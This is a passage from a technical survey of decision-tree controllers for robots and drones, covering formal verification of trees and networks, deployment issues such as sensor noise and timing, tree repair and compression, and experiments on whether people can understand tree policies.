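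Trees are more reliable for finding faults in a network than for ruling them out. When Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues encoded their taxi-driving network directly, Z3 could not handle even very small problems. With a tree controlling the taxi, they used Z3 to generate thousands of runs within minutes, including one in which the taxi drove in a loop without collecting anyone. They replayed the runs with the network, which reproduced many of them. A fault that appears in the replay is real, however badly the tree imitates the network.

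They also suggest a way to make proofs about the tree apply to the network. Each leaf would list several actions, always including the one the network picks. If every choice from these lists is safe, the network is safe. They had not built such a tree. It would require a proof for each leaf that the network never picks an action outside the list, but this is much easier than verifying a whole run because it concerns only one decision in one box.

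### Verifying the network directly

If the network is going to control the robot, it makes sense to verify the network itself where possible. The tool COOL-MC does this for models with a manageable number of states. As Farooq and Iqbal describe it, COOL-MC queries the network for its actions and builds the resulting Markov chain. The model checker then analyses the network's own decisions, so it doesn't matter how faithfully a tree would reproduce them. Because a network can answer a million queries quickly, there is little reason to substitute a tree for it in a small model with one robot.

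Farooq and Iqbal chose trees because COOL-MC handles only single agents and can't represent drones that exchange messages. Their networks are also recurrent, so they carry an internal memory from one step to the next. The states of an exact Markov chain would have to include this memory, which consists of continuous numbers.

Direct methods can also work with continuous states. Predicate abstraction proved that the wheeled robot never hits a wall when controlled by one of its networks, and the proof time did not increase with the robot's starting distance. But networks often take far longer to verify than trees, and many attempts run out of time.

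### Deploying the tree and repairing its faults

The other way to remove the difference between tree and network is to run the tree on the robot. The proof then applies to the controller that makes the decisions, and the network is used only for training. For the drones, this removes the random errors from the leaves of the model and lowers the collision probability from 0.3% to 0.25%. The estimates of how the other drones behave should then also come from running the trees.

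A tree that performs well in simulation can still fail verification. König and colleagues selected six cart-pole controllers with nearly perfect scores, and none was provably safe for 200 steps. One failed from only 12 of 100 million starting states. A test with 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a failure.

VESPA uses failed proofs to improve the tree. It starts with an axis-aligned tree, in the experiments one that SYMPOL had trained directly, and repeats four steps:

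1. Follow the set of reachable states, one step at a time, until part of it becomes unsafe.
2. Trace the unsafe part back through the recorded actions, by ten steps for cart-pole.
3. Train the tree further, starting half of the runs in the traced-back regions and the rest in the usual starting states.
4. Verify the new tree and keep it only if the proof is at least as good as before.

Tracing back is necessary because the tree can't learn how to prevent a fall from states where the pole has already fallen too far. For mountain car, where the failure is never reaching the goal, VESPA goes back to the start of the run.

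König and colleagues compared VESPA with the same procedure without the traced-back regions. "Score" is the average reward in simulation.

| Measure | Original trees | VESPA | Ordinary further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: steps proved safe, average | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: score | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car: runs ending in a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
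| Mountain car: score | 84 | 92 | 92 |

Ordinary training with repeated verification achieved most of the improvement. The traced-back regions mainly made it faster. On cart-pole, VESPA improved as much in two rounds as ordinary training did in ten. The cart-pole trees got worse at balancing for the full 500 steps of the scoring runs, probably because the further training stopped each run at step 200.

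The verifier did not complete a proof over all 200 steps for any cart-pole tree, and it ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. Schilling and colleagues had already proved their five-node cart-pole tree safe for unlimited time, although König and colleagues say that earlier proofs for cart-pole trees covered only ten steps. The tasks differ in detail, and VESPA's trees can have up to 128 leaves, but the five-node result suggests trying a much smaller tree before buying more memory.

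False alarms were rare on mountain car. When König and colleagues simulated the starting regions that lacked a proof, 98.6% contained a run that missed the goal. Their verifier also rounds every bound outwards, so its proofs hold despite rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

### The model and the robot

Even when the tree itself is deployed, the model still differs from the robot. The drones in the model move exactly one cell at a time, and nothing disturbs them. The collision probability also assumes starting positions spread evenly over the grid, so a team that takes off close together could be less safe. Farooq and Iqbal can repeat the verification for other starting positions without retraining the trees, and they also recommend monitoring the drones in flight.

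Verification can cover some of these differences if their size has a known limit. If a distance sensor is accurate to within 0.1, the verifier can allow both actions whenever the true distance is within 0.1 of a threshold. The sets of states then grow faster, and some proofs will fail. Numerical errors need similar treatment. In *SOS*, Ashok and colleagues synthesised their safe controllers on a grid, using a simulation method with guaranteed error bounds so that the result also holds for the continuous model. The proof doesn't cover anything the equations leave out, such as a worn brake or a gust of wind.

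## Running the tree on a robot

A robot runs a decision tree in a short loop. It reads its sensors, computes the state variables, follows the tree to a leaf and sends that leaf's action to the motors. Following the tree takes the least computation of these steps, and most practical problems arise in the others.

### Memory and computing time

dtControl automatically writes a tree as nested if-else statements in C, which Ashok and colleagues intended both for simulation and for embedded devices. A program can also store the nodes as a list and follow them in a loop:

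```
i = 0
while node[i] is a test:
    if state[node[i].variable] < node[i].threshold: i = i + 1
    else: i = node[i].link
return node[i].link
```

The true branch always starts right after its test, so a test only has to store the position of its false branch. A leaf stores its action in the same field.

A decision takes at most as many comparisons as the tree is deep. A balanced tree with L leaves has depth log₂ L, rounded up. The bouncing ball's shield has 2,972 regions, merged from 1,430,000 cells. A balanced tree with one leaf per region has 5,943 nodes but needs at most 12 comparisons per decision, since log₂ 2,972 ≈ 11.5.

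Suppose each node takes 8 bytes: 4 for the threshold, 2 for the variable and 2 for the link. The tree then needs about 48 kB, while a table with one byte per cell needs 1.43 MB, or 30 times as much. But the ball has only two actions, so two bits per cell are enough to record which ones the shield allows. This shrinks the table to 358 kB, only 7.5 times the size of the tree. The saving is much smaller than the 481-fold reduction in regions because a node takes more memory than a table entry.

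The table is probably faster than the tree, too. On a regular grid, a program can find the right cell with one subtraction and one division per variable, then read a single entry. The tree's main advantage is that it fits on a smaller chip.

Real trees are deeper or larger than this estimate, because some tests cut through regions and learning algorithms don't try to balance the branches. In *MSVIPER*, Roth, Liang and colleagues (2022) learned trees with 411, 1,681 and 2,651 nodes for robot navigation. Balanced trees of these sizes would have depths of 8, 10 and 11, but the actual depths were 16, 20 and 25. The extra depth hardly affects speed. If a comparison takes a microsecond, 25 comparisons take about 0.1% of a 0.02-second control period. The depth also sets a fixed upper limit on decision time, which is useful because engineers have to know the worst case.

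A small tree also reduces the data a controller has to send. For the ten-room heating system, Ashok and colleagues note that four symbols are enough, one for each leaf, so each decision takes two bits.

### Sensors, thresholds and timing

A real robot has to measure or estimate every variable that the tree tests, whereas a simulator can supply exact values. Roth and colleagues therefore built their trees on what a lidar, a laser distance sensor, can detect. Each scan contains 512 distances, which their software reduces to a grid of 70 cells around the robot. The tree's inputs are the last three grids, the distance and direction of the goal, and the previous action, 213 numbers in all. The robot can always supply these inputs, but a reader learns less from a test on a single grid cell than they would from a test on "distance to the nearest person".

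Measurements also contain noise, which matters most near a threshold. Suppose the go/brake robot is following a moving obstacle at high speed and at a distance of exactly 4, its tree's threshold between "brake" and "go". If the sensor's errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, the action changes at half of all steps on average, which is 25 times a second for a robot that makes 50 decisions per second.

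One remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the robot starts braking when the distance falls below 3.9 and does not go again until it exceeds 4.1. Another is to average several readings, but this delays the robot's reaction. Both change the controller, so any safety proof has to cover the new version, including its memory of earlier actions or readings.

A third solution is to use a permissive tree and keep the robot's previous action for as long as the current leaf allows it, which Ashok and colleagues call "lazy". This prevents switching only where the leaves on both sides of the threshold share an action. If the tree represents a shield, the lazy approach preserves its guarantee, but the guarantee still depends on the robot identifying the correct leaf.

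Neural controllers can have the same trouble. *NavRep* (2020) describes tests of one on a real Pepper robot, which had to patrol among people and obstacles. The robot reached all its goals, but it moved jerkily and sometimes oscillated for several seconds in front of an obstacle, partly because the training simulator included neither the robot's inertia nor sensor noise. A tree that copied this network faithfully would have the same faults.

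The time between decisions also has to match the model. A robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.2 metres in a control period of 0.1 seconds. If its loop takes 0.15 seconds, it covers 0.3 metres and may start braking 0.1 metres later than in the model. Deciding more often than in the model can cause problems too. A shield computed for decisions every 0.1 seconds guarantees a safe action only at those moments, and between them the state may lie in a cell with no allowed action. If the period varies on the real robot, the designer should include that variation in the model. Brorholt and colleagues explain that UPPAAL Coshy can handle such models.

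### Distilling and editing trees for ground robots

MSVIPER extends VIPER, the distillation algorithm that gives more weight to states where a mistake is costly, and Roth and colleagues tested its trees on real robots. They first train a neural network in a series of increasingly difficult simulated scenarios. They then collect the tree's training data from all of these scenarios, whereas their version of ordinary VIPER uses only one. These are the results in simulation:

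| Task | Controller | Reward per step | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | Network | 0.29 | – |
| | VIPER, one scenario | 0.23 | 2,651 |
| | MSVIPER | 0.30 | 411 |
| Finding and following a person | Network | 0.46 | – |
| | VIPER, one scenario | 0.10 | 2,073 |
| | MSVIPER | 0.19 | 1,681 |

The MSVIPER tree avoided obstacles as well as the network and was much smaller than the VIPER tree. In following a person through a warehouse, which Roth and colleagues tested only in simulation, the MSVIPER tree earned less than half of the network's reward. Drift may be part of the reason, because in their description of the algorithm the network drives in every round, which they acknowledge could be a problem.

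The obstacle-avoiding trees drove two small wheeled robots, a Jackal and a TurtleBot, in laboratories with furniture and moving people. On uneven ground outdoors, the trees drove a larger robot, a Husky, and performed much like the network.

They also repaired faulty trees by editing the nodes, without retraining. One fault was freezing, where a robot surrounded by obstacles stops and never moves again. A program examines every leaf whose action is "stop". If a leaf's box includes situations where the obstacles are standing still, the program replaces "stop" with a turn on the spot, away from the side with more obstacles.

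Oscillation, where the robot keeps turning left and right, is harder to find from the tree alone, so the program runs the tree in simulation and records which leaves are active when the robot oscillates. If a leaf is active only during oscillation, the program gives it a slower action. Otherwise, the program replaces the leaf with a test that separates the oscillating states from the rest, so that the robot slows only in the oscillating states.

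One way to reduce shaking on uneven ground is to shift the thresholds of all tests on how fast the robot is tilting. A person tries different shifts until the ride is smooth enough. Another is to use slower actions in the leaves below certain tests.

| Fault | Nodes in tree | Nodes changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing, indoors | 319 | 12 | 100% | 5% |
| Oscillation, indoors | 1,429 | 11 | 96% | 6% |
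| Vibration, outdoors | 17 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Oscillation, outdoors | 17 | 2 | 0.092 | 0.076 |

The indoor improvements are large, but Roth and colleagues picked trees that had these faults, and not all of their trees froze. The results also don't separate real runs from simulated ones, and they cover only the fault that each edit targeted. An edit can cause new problems in other situations that the same leaf covers. For example, if a leaf covers both stationary and moving obstacles, the repair for freezing makes the robot turn in both cases, even if stopping was the better response to someone walking past. Roth and colleagues accept that some routes may become slightly worse.

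This is an advantage of trees, because nobody could make such a repair in a neural network by changing 12 of its parameters. But a person has to write a detection program for each kind of fault, and any earlier proof about the tree no longer applies after the edit.

### Compressing a plan for a quarry

A controller can also be made small enough for a vehicle's computer without turning it into a tree. In *Correctness-guaranteed strategy synthesis and compression for multi-agent autonomous systems*, Gu, Jensen and colleagues (2022) present MoCReL, which shortens a table of Q-values by deleting the rows the controller never uses. They tried it on models of a quarry, based on a case from Volvo Construction Equipment, where self-driving wheel loaders and trucks must move a certain amount of stone. They did not run it on real vehicles.

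MoCReL works as follows:

1. Simulate the vehicles and use Q-learning to fill a table with a score for each state and action.
2. Let a model checker explore everything that can happen if the vehicles always take an action with the highest score, however long each task takes within its limits.
3. Mark every table entry that the model checker uses.
4. If the vehicles always reach their goal, delete all unmarked entries. Otherwise, collect more simulated runs and start again.

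The compressed table is correct because the model checker covered every situation that can arise under the controller and never used the deleted entries. In the best case, with one wheel loader and three trucks, the table shrank from 103 MB to 0.05 MB. Another table went from almost 78,000 rows to fewer than 50. But the savings varied widely. One table shrank only from 1.4 to 0.6 MB, and a small one apparently grew from 0.02 to 0.1 MB.

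The method produced a provably correct plan for 41 of 50 models. In one of the failures, controllers learned from a few hundred runs reached the goal with an estimated probability above 97%. But even 100,000 runs did not produce a plan that passed the exhaustive check.

MoCReL only works with discrete variables, such as which task a truck is doing, because continuous ones would make the table infinitely long. Its guarantee also covers only what is in the model. If a vehicle reaches a state missing from the table, the controller may choose any available action. Converting the compressed table into a tree would be an obvious next step. A table with fewer than 50 rows gives a tree with fewer than 100 nodes, though the tree's actions in the missing states would be unchecked.

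### Planning again during the flight

In their Aalborg University student project, *Exploring Unknown Environments with UPPAAL STRATEGO*, Lauritsen and Axelsen used Stratego to make a drone map an unknown room and find the pumps in it. They connected Stratego to the drone through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework that passes sensor data and commands between a robot's programs.

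The project's drone followed plans from Stratego rather than a decision tree. Stratego receives the current map and the drone's position, learns a controller for that situation, and simulates it to produce a list of the next 10 to 30 actions. The drone carries these out one by one. Before each action, a shield checks the latest map and can block the move. If it does, the drone turns around once to look again. If the shield still blocks the move, Stratego makes a new plan.

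Most of the tests used a simulated X500 drone. In the best version, the drone finished all ten runs, averaging 4.6 minutes and 54 actions per run. A simple search for the nearest unexplored spot took 87 actions but only 4.1 minutes. The learned plans used fewer actions, but each took about 14 seconds to compute. The drone had to wait for a plan seven times per flight, which took up over a third of the time.

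A tree learned in advance would run in microseconds, but it would not suit this task. The state includes the map, which has 24,480 cells for this room and grows during the flight. The tree would need tests that work for rooms nobody has seen yet.

The shields did not make the drone completely safe either. In the first series, which had a fault in the model, 4 to 12 of every 100 flights probably ended in a crash, depending on the settings. The simple search, which used the same shield during flight, had 6 suspected crashes. Stratego's model assumes that a command to move one metre moves the drone exactly one metre, but the simulated drone drifts and overshoots.

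Lauritsen and Axelsen also demonstrated the system on a real TurtleBot3 in a room of 2.4 by 3.6 metres, where it found the one target in three minutes. The robot's position estimate soon became too inaccurate for it to drive straight, possibly because its wheels were dirty. Its lidar also had trouble detecting some rubbish bins, so the researchers placed another material next to the bins. A tree would have had the same difficulties, because a wrong position or a missing obstacle leads to the wrong leaf.

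### Continuous motor commands

The controllers so far choose from a short list of actions. Many motors instead take a continuous command, such as a steering angle, which a tree with one constant action per leaf can only approximate in steps. Suppose the right steering angle is proportional to a car's distance from the centre of its lane and ranges from −30° to 30°. With n equal steps, the error is up to 30/n degrees, so 12 leaves give an error of up to 2.5° and 60 leaves up to 0.5°. The car also jerks whenever it crosses from one step to the next. A single formula, "angle = −k × distance", would give the exact angle without these jerks.

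This gets much worse with several motors. A walking robot with 12 joints, each of which can take ten positions, has 10¹² possible combined actions. Using a separate tree for each joint avoids listing the combinations, but a reader then has to follow 12 paths to understand one movement.

The simplest solution is to limit the robot to a fixed set of actions. MSVIPER requires discrete actions, so Roth and colleagues gave their outdoor robot 15, combining three forward speeds with five turning speeds. This is often enough for a wheeled robot, but hardly enough to control a leg.

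Another solution is to add up the outputs of many trees. Acero and Li (2024) did this in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion* for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, though only in simulation. They used boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the error left by the earlier ones. Each leaf still holds a constant, but the sums can take so many values that the output is almost continuous. The trees set a target angle for each joint fifty times a second, and a simple controller in the joint pushes the leg towards it. The leg therefore moves gradually even if the target jumps, although the force on the joint still changes suddenly.

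A variant of DAgger trained the trees to imitate a neural network. At first the network supplied every action, but its share gradually fell to one in eight, with the trees supplying the rest. Without this transition, the robot's movements were unstable. Training the network took 205 hours, and distilling it into trees then took ten minutes of simulated walking per gait.

For walking, trotting, pacing and bounding, the boosted trees explained 95–99% of the variation in the network's commands and earned 2% to just over 10% more reward than the network. Short mathematical formulas explained only 66–73%, and with them the robot fell out of step after a couple of strides. Trees can therefore control a legged robot, at least in a simulator, but the boosted trees are much harder to read than a single small tree. There were probably 1,200 of them, because the software library defaults to 100 trees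 per output and the robot has 12 joints.

A single tree can also produce continuous commands if its leaves contain formulas. Paleja, Niu and colleagues, in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, put a linear formula in each leaf and kept the tests axis-aligned. They trained the trees directly by reinforcement learning and could limit the number of variables in each formula. These are the average scores on six simulated tasks, with the number of leaves in brackets:

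| Task | Constant leaves | Two variables per formula | All variables | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 984 (32) | 1,000 (4) | 1,000 (2) | 1,000 |
| Lunar lander | 192 (32) | 258 (8) | 301 (8) | 299 |
| Lane keeping | 374 (16) | 459 (16) | 477 (16) | 478 |
| Ring road, one lane | 121 (16) | 122 (16) | 121 (16) | 122 |
| Ring road, several lanes | 1,272 (16) | 1,280 (16) | 1,249 (16) | 1,012 |
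| Figure-eight road | 1,004 (16) | 1,089 (16) | 994 (16) | 1,104 |

Formulas helped most with the lunar lander and with lane keeping, where small corrections matter. On the ring roads, constant leaves did about as well. On the figure-eight road, a distilled tree with 16 constant leaves scored 1,114, the highest score in the comparison. Constant leaves are therefore worth trying first.

Paleja and colleagues report that their trees beat neural networks by 33% on the multi-lane ring road. This figure matches a comparison with the average score of three networks of different sizes, the smallest of which did very badly. The best network scored 1,240, only 3% below the best tree. The difference in size is more impressive, since the largest network had 83,458 parameters and the tree with two variables per formula had 205.

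Even with formulas in the leaves, the command can still jump, because two neighbouring leaves usually give different commands at the threshold between them. Sensor noise can then make the motor switch back and forth. Engineers can limit how fast a command may change, but the verifier then has to include both this limit and the previous command in its model.

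## Whether people can understand the tree

Whether a tree is transparent depends on what the reader wants from it. A reader can easily trace a single decision in almost any axis-aligned tree, but can understand the whole controller only if the tree is small. Roth and colleagues stopped a robot from freezing by changing 12 of the 319 nodes in its tree, but they wrote a program to find those nodes instead of reading the whole tree. A reader also can't learn from a tree of actions why an action is good, because the conversion discards the Q-values.

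### Tracing a decision and grasping the controller

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction between tracing one decision and grasping the whole tree from the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who discusses both under the name "simulatability". In the drone trees of Farooq and Iqbal, tracing is much easier than grasping. Each tree has about 1,800 tests, but a decision uses at most 15 of them. After a collision, an investigator could check those 15 comparisons against the drone's log in a few minutes, but would learn little about the rest of the tree.

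A small tree can reveal a controller's whole plan. Silva and colleagues trained a tree for drones that must stay above two spreading wildfires. The drones can fly in four directions, but the tree only sends them north or west. This works because the simulated fires always spread from the south-east to the north-west. Someone who reads the tree can see at once that it would probably fail if the wind turned.

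Predicting a whole run is harder than tracing one decision, even with a small tree. A robot that makes 50 decisions per second follows 3,000 paths through the tree in a minute, and each action affects which path comes next. Simulating the run is more practical than predicting it by reading the tree.

### Knowing why an action is good

A converter can keep some of the missing information by noting at each leaf how much better the chosen action is than the alternative. The go/brake tree then looks like this:

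```
if d < 4:
    if v < 1:
        if d < 2: brake   (better by 0.5)
        else:     go      (better by 0.5)
    else: brake           (better by at least 9)
else: go                  (better by 4)
```

From the numbers, a reader can now see which decision matters most, but not what would go wrong if the fast robot kept going. To find that out, one can simulate both actions and compare the results. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) describes trees that include numerical predictions of future behaviour. These trees are for tasks in which a person approves each action or carries out the recommendation, such as planning vaccinations.

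Rewriting a decision path in plain language adds no reasons for the decision. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled game-playing networks into trees and used a language model to explain the trees' decisions. For one state in Ms. Pac-Man, the language model only repeated the path, writing that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs.

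Their tree for landing a spacecraft is easier to understand. In one example, it fires the main engine after two tests on vertical speed and one on rotation. Most readers will conclude that the craft is falling and needs to slow down, but they infer this from their own knowledge of physics. The tree would look the same if the controller had learned to fire the engine for some other reason.

### Experiments with people

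Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three controllers for balancing a pole on a cart: a tree, a decision list and a neural network. A decision list is a tree in which the true branch of every test leads straight to an action. The participants worked out each controller's action in five states and then rated how understandable and usable it was. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both higher. Silva and colleagues report only times and ratings, so it is unclear whether the participants made fewer mistakes with the tree and the list.

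This experiment used a simplified network with rounded weights and no activation functions. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up on it.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) does report accuracy, from an online experiment with 34 people. It used trees with linear formulas in the leaves, like those of Paleja and colleagues. Participants calculated a car's acceleration and lane-change commands from a tree, from a written version with one paragraph per leaf, and from a network. Each format covered three traffic situations, for a total of six answers per format. Participants gave more correct answers with the tree than with the network, took less time and found the tree more interpretable. They did about equally well with the tree and the written version.

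Participants did not improve with practice. They were fastest and most accurate on the first situation, perhaps because they got tired or because the later situations involved more cars. Seeing a picture of the traffic didn't help either, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, since it divided people by driving task and by whether they saw the picture into four groups of eight or nine.

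A larger experiment did find a difference between trees and text. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports on 231 people recruited online, who predicted an agent's actions from a tree, a program or one of two text versions. They predicted better with the tree than with either text version, but preferred using text. Participants with little computing experience, however, predicted better with one of the text versions than with the tree. An engineer and a machine operator may therefore need to see the same controller in different forms, which software can easily provide by turning each leaf of a small tree into a sentence.

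Qian and colleagues tested 50 people on a tree for Ms. Pac-Man. The participants worked out the tree's action in four game states and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. They saw no other format, so the experiment can't show that trees are easier to follow than other formats. The participants also probably worked with a different tree from the published one, because the four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, while the published tree starts by comparing feature 13 with 0.81.

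Trust ratings are weak evidence of understanding. People may trust a tree because it is simple, even if it performs badly, as the three-node tree for the cruise control does.

Together, these experiments support the claim that people can trace decisions more easily in a small tree than in a network. They provide much less evidence about whether people understand the whole controller, because each task concerned only one action. A better test would be to plant a fault in a tree and see whether engineers find it. The closest example so far is that Ashok and colleagues found a bug in the cruise control model by reading an 11-node tree. But they were not typical readers, because they had derived the tree's tests from the equations of motion themselves.

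### Node count as a measure of understanding

Many papers judge whether people can understand a tree by its size, without testing it on people. Kohler and colleagues criticise Bastani, Topin, Marton and their co-authors for this, and papers that build exact trees do the same. Ashok and colleagues call a tree with 987 nodes too large to explain. Kinská and colleagues set the limit at 15 nodes, though they acknowledge that complicated tests can make even a small tree hard to understand. Chakraborty and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is best. I find it plausible that people can read a tree with 15 nodes but not one with 987, but these papers don't test either size on readers.

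Node count is also a poor measure of how hard it is to trace a decision. A balanced tree with 1,023 nodes needs nine comparisons per decision, while a decision list of the same size may need 511. Average path length is a better measure, ideally weighted by how often the robot uses each path.

Kohler and colleagues propose two measures that also work for other kinds of controller. They rewrite each controller as a plain Python program with every operation spelled out. They use the program's running time as a proxy for the effort of tracing a decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program. They applied this to about 40,000 small controllers distilled from neural networks. Trees ran faster than networks, but a small network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between performance and simplicity was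 a network for the lunar lander and a tree for Pong.

These measures probably understate the advantage of trees for human readers. A processor multiplies about as easily as it compares, but people find multiplying harder. One of the simplest controllers in the collection, a linear one for mountain car, requires six multiplications per decision, with factors such as −30.830, and most people would rather follow ten comparisons than do that arithmetic.

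### Choosing variables that people understand

A tree is only as understandable as the variables in its tests. Much of the drone trees' fidelity comes from engineered features, and the most common ones are easy to picture. The distance to the nearest target accounts for 18% of the tests, the number of drones within radio range for 12% and the distance to the boundary for 9%.

Other features are harder to interpret. One measures how varied the drone's last five moves were. Another is the "attention" that the network gives to a neighbour's message, sorted into four levels. Farooq and Iqbal compute these levels with a lookup table taken from the trained network, so understanding such a test still requires interpreting the network, though fewer than 3% of the tests use attention. The messages are also hard to interpret, because the drones' 128 codes got their meanings during training. A reader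 can easily check whether a certain code has arrived, but has to study when the drones send it to find out what it means.

Every variable in Qian and colleagues' Atari trees has this problem, because the inputs are 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers have no clear meaning and hope to replace them with meaningful features.

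A feature can make a tree shorter by moving complexity from the tree into the feature's definition. In the extreme case, the feature is "the action the network would choose". The tree then needs only one leaf per action and has perfect fidelity, but it doesn't explain how the network chooses. A fair measure of a tree's size should therefore include the definitions of its features. It also helps if engineers can check each feature on the robot, as they can with a distance in metres.

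### Reading part of a large tree

An engineer who can't read a whole tree may still be able to read the part that matters for safety. To extract it, one chooses a box of states, such as all states in which the robot is fast, and follows the tree from the root. Where a test has the same result throughout the box, one deletes the test and keeps only the branch that applies. If two branches then end in the same action, they become one leaf. For v ≥ 1, the seven-node go/brake tree shrinks to three nodes:

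```
if d < 4: brake
else: go
```

This smaller tree is exact for every fast state, so nothing is lost within the box.

How much a large tree shrinks within the chosen box depends on which variables it tests. A balanced tree with ten tests on every path has 1,024 leaves. Eight leaves remain if the box settles seven tests on each path, but 128 remain if it settles three, which is still too many to read comfortably. In the drone trees, fixing the distance to the boundary would settle at most 9% of the tests directly, so the engineer would have to fix several variables at once.

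Readers can also simplify the tree by asking about only one action. To find out when a car accelerates, for example, they can relabel all other actions as "don't accelerate" and merge leaves wherever possible. This can shrink the tree a lot if most of its tests only decide between braking and coasting.

An extracted part of the tree can give a false sense of safety because it leaves out how the robot reaches the states it covers. For d < 2, the go/brake tree shrinks to a single leaf, "brake", but a robot that arrives too fast will crash even if it brakes. The mistake would then be in the part for larger distances, which the engineer hasn't read. Extraction is useful for reviewing decisions, but a safety proof still has to cover the whole tree and the robot's motion.

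dtControl 2.0 has a graphical interface that helps with this kind of partial reading. The user can inspect the tree and watch its decisions during a simulated run. Ashok and colleagues suggest starting with a small determinised tree and then rebuilding the important parts to be more permissive, so that the controller performs better where it matters.

### Sharing repeated parts

Some trees are large because they contain the same rule several times. Suppose a robot should brake if a wall is near and the robot is fast, or if a person is near and approaching. If the tree tests for the wall first, it has to repeat the rule about the person, once for when no wall is near and once for when a wall is near but the robot is slow. The smallest tree for this controller has 13 nodes, six of which are tests. A diagram in which both branches lead to a single copy of the rule has six nodes, four for the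 tests and one each for braking and not braking.

Chakraborty and colleagues' hybrid diagrams, called predicate decision diagrams, share rules in this way. Their software learns an ordinary tree, collects its tests and puts them in one fixed order for all paths. It then merges identical parts and looks for a better order. A fixed order can create redundant tests, such as checking whether x > 0 after confirming that x > 2, so the software removes branches that no state can reach. Finally, it simplifies the diagram by ignoring states for which the original controller has no entry.

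The fixed order can cost more than the sharing saves. For one mutual exclusion protocol, it first increased the number of tests from 85,685 to 1.3 million, and the later steps reduced this to 72,192. Here are some of the final results, counting only tests:

| Controller | Tree | Diagram | Shared nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating, ten rooms | 8,648 | 344 | 211 |
| Road traffic | 6,286 | 2,350 | 1,538 |
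| Cruise control | 493 | 476 | 66 |
| Pole on a cart | 126 | 126 | 0 |
| Exploding blocks world | 2,490 | 3,635 | 1,346 |

Across 25 controllers, the diagrams were 16% smaller than the trees on average. They were smaller in eight cases, the same size in eight and larger in nine. The biggest reductions came from large permissive controllers, but determinisation, which chooses one action per state, shrinks the trees for these controllers far more. It reduces the ten-room heating tree to three tests, compared with 344 in the diagram. Diagrams are therefore most useful when the controller has to keep all its allowed actions, as a shield does.

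Chakraborty and colleagues compare sharing to avoiding duplicate code, which makes programs easier to understand. This is reasonable, since a reader has to study a shared rule only once. But the fixed order can place tests where they seem unnatural, and the states that reach a shared node no longer form a single box. Someone who wants to know when the robot brakes has to trace every path that leads to the "brake" node. An experiment with readers would be needed to show whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

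### Explaining a substitute

A tree distilled from a network shows how the tree makes decisions, and the network may decide differently. Paleja and colleagues object to such explanations because they aren't guaranteed to be accurate in all states and can therefore lead people to false conclusions. In the lunar lander results of Qian and colleagues, for example, one tree agreed with its network in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the network's reward, so anyone who studied it to understand the network would be studying a much worse controller.

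Higher fidelity doesn't fully answer the objection, because two controllers can choose the same actions for different reasons. Suppose that in a simulator, the floor is always wet within 2 metres of a wall and dry everywhere else. The network has learned to brake on wet floors, while the tree brakes within 2 metres of a wall. The tree's fidelity in the simulator is 100%. In a real building with a puddle more than 2 metres from any wall, the network brakes at the puddle and the tree doesn't, so an engineer who relied on the tree would wrongly predict that the network won't brake there.

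The best way to ensure that the tree's explanations are faithful is to run the tree on the robot in place of the network, because the path through the tree is then the procedure that selects the action. This is a good solution if the tree performs well enough, but Roth and colleagues' person-following tree did not.

If the network has to stay in control, an engineer can still use the tree to choose experiments on it, because each test in the tree is a specific guess about what affects the network's output. In the puddle example, the engineer could query the network about a dry floor next to a wall and a wet floor far from any wall. The two answers would show that the network reacts to water and not to walls.
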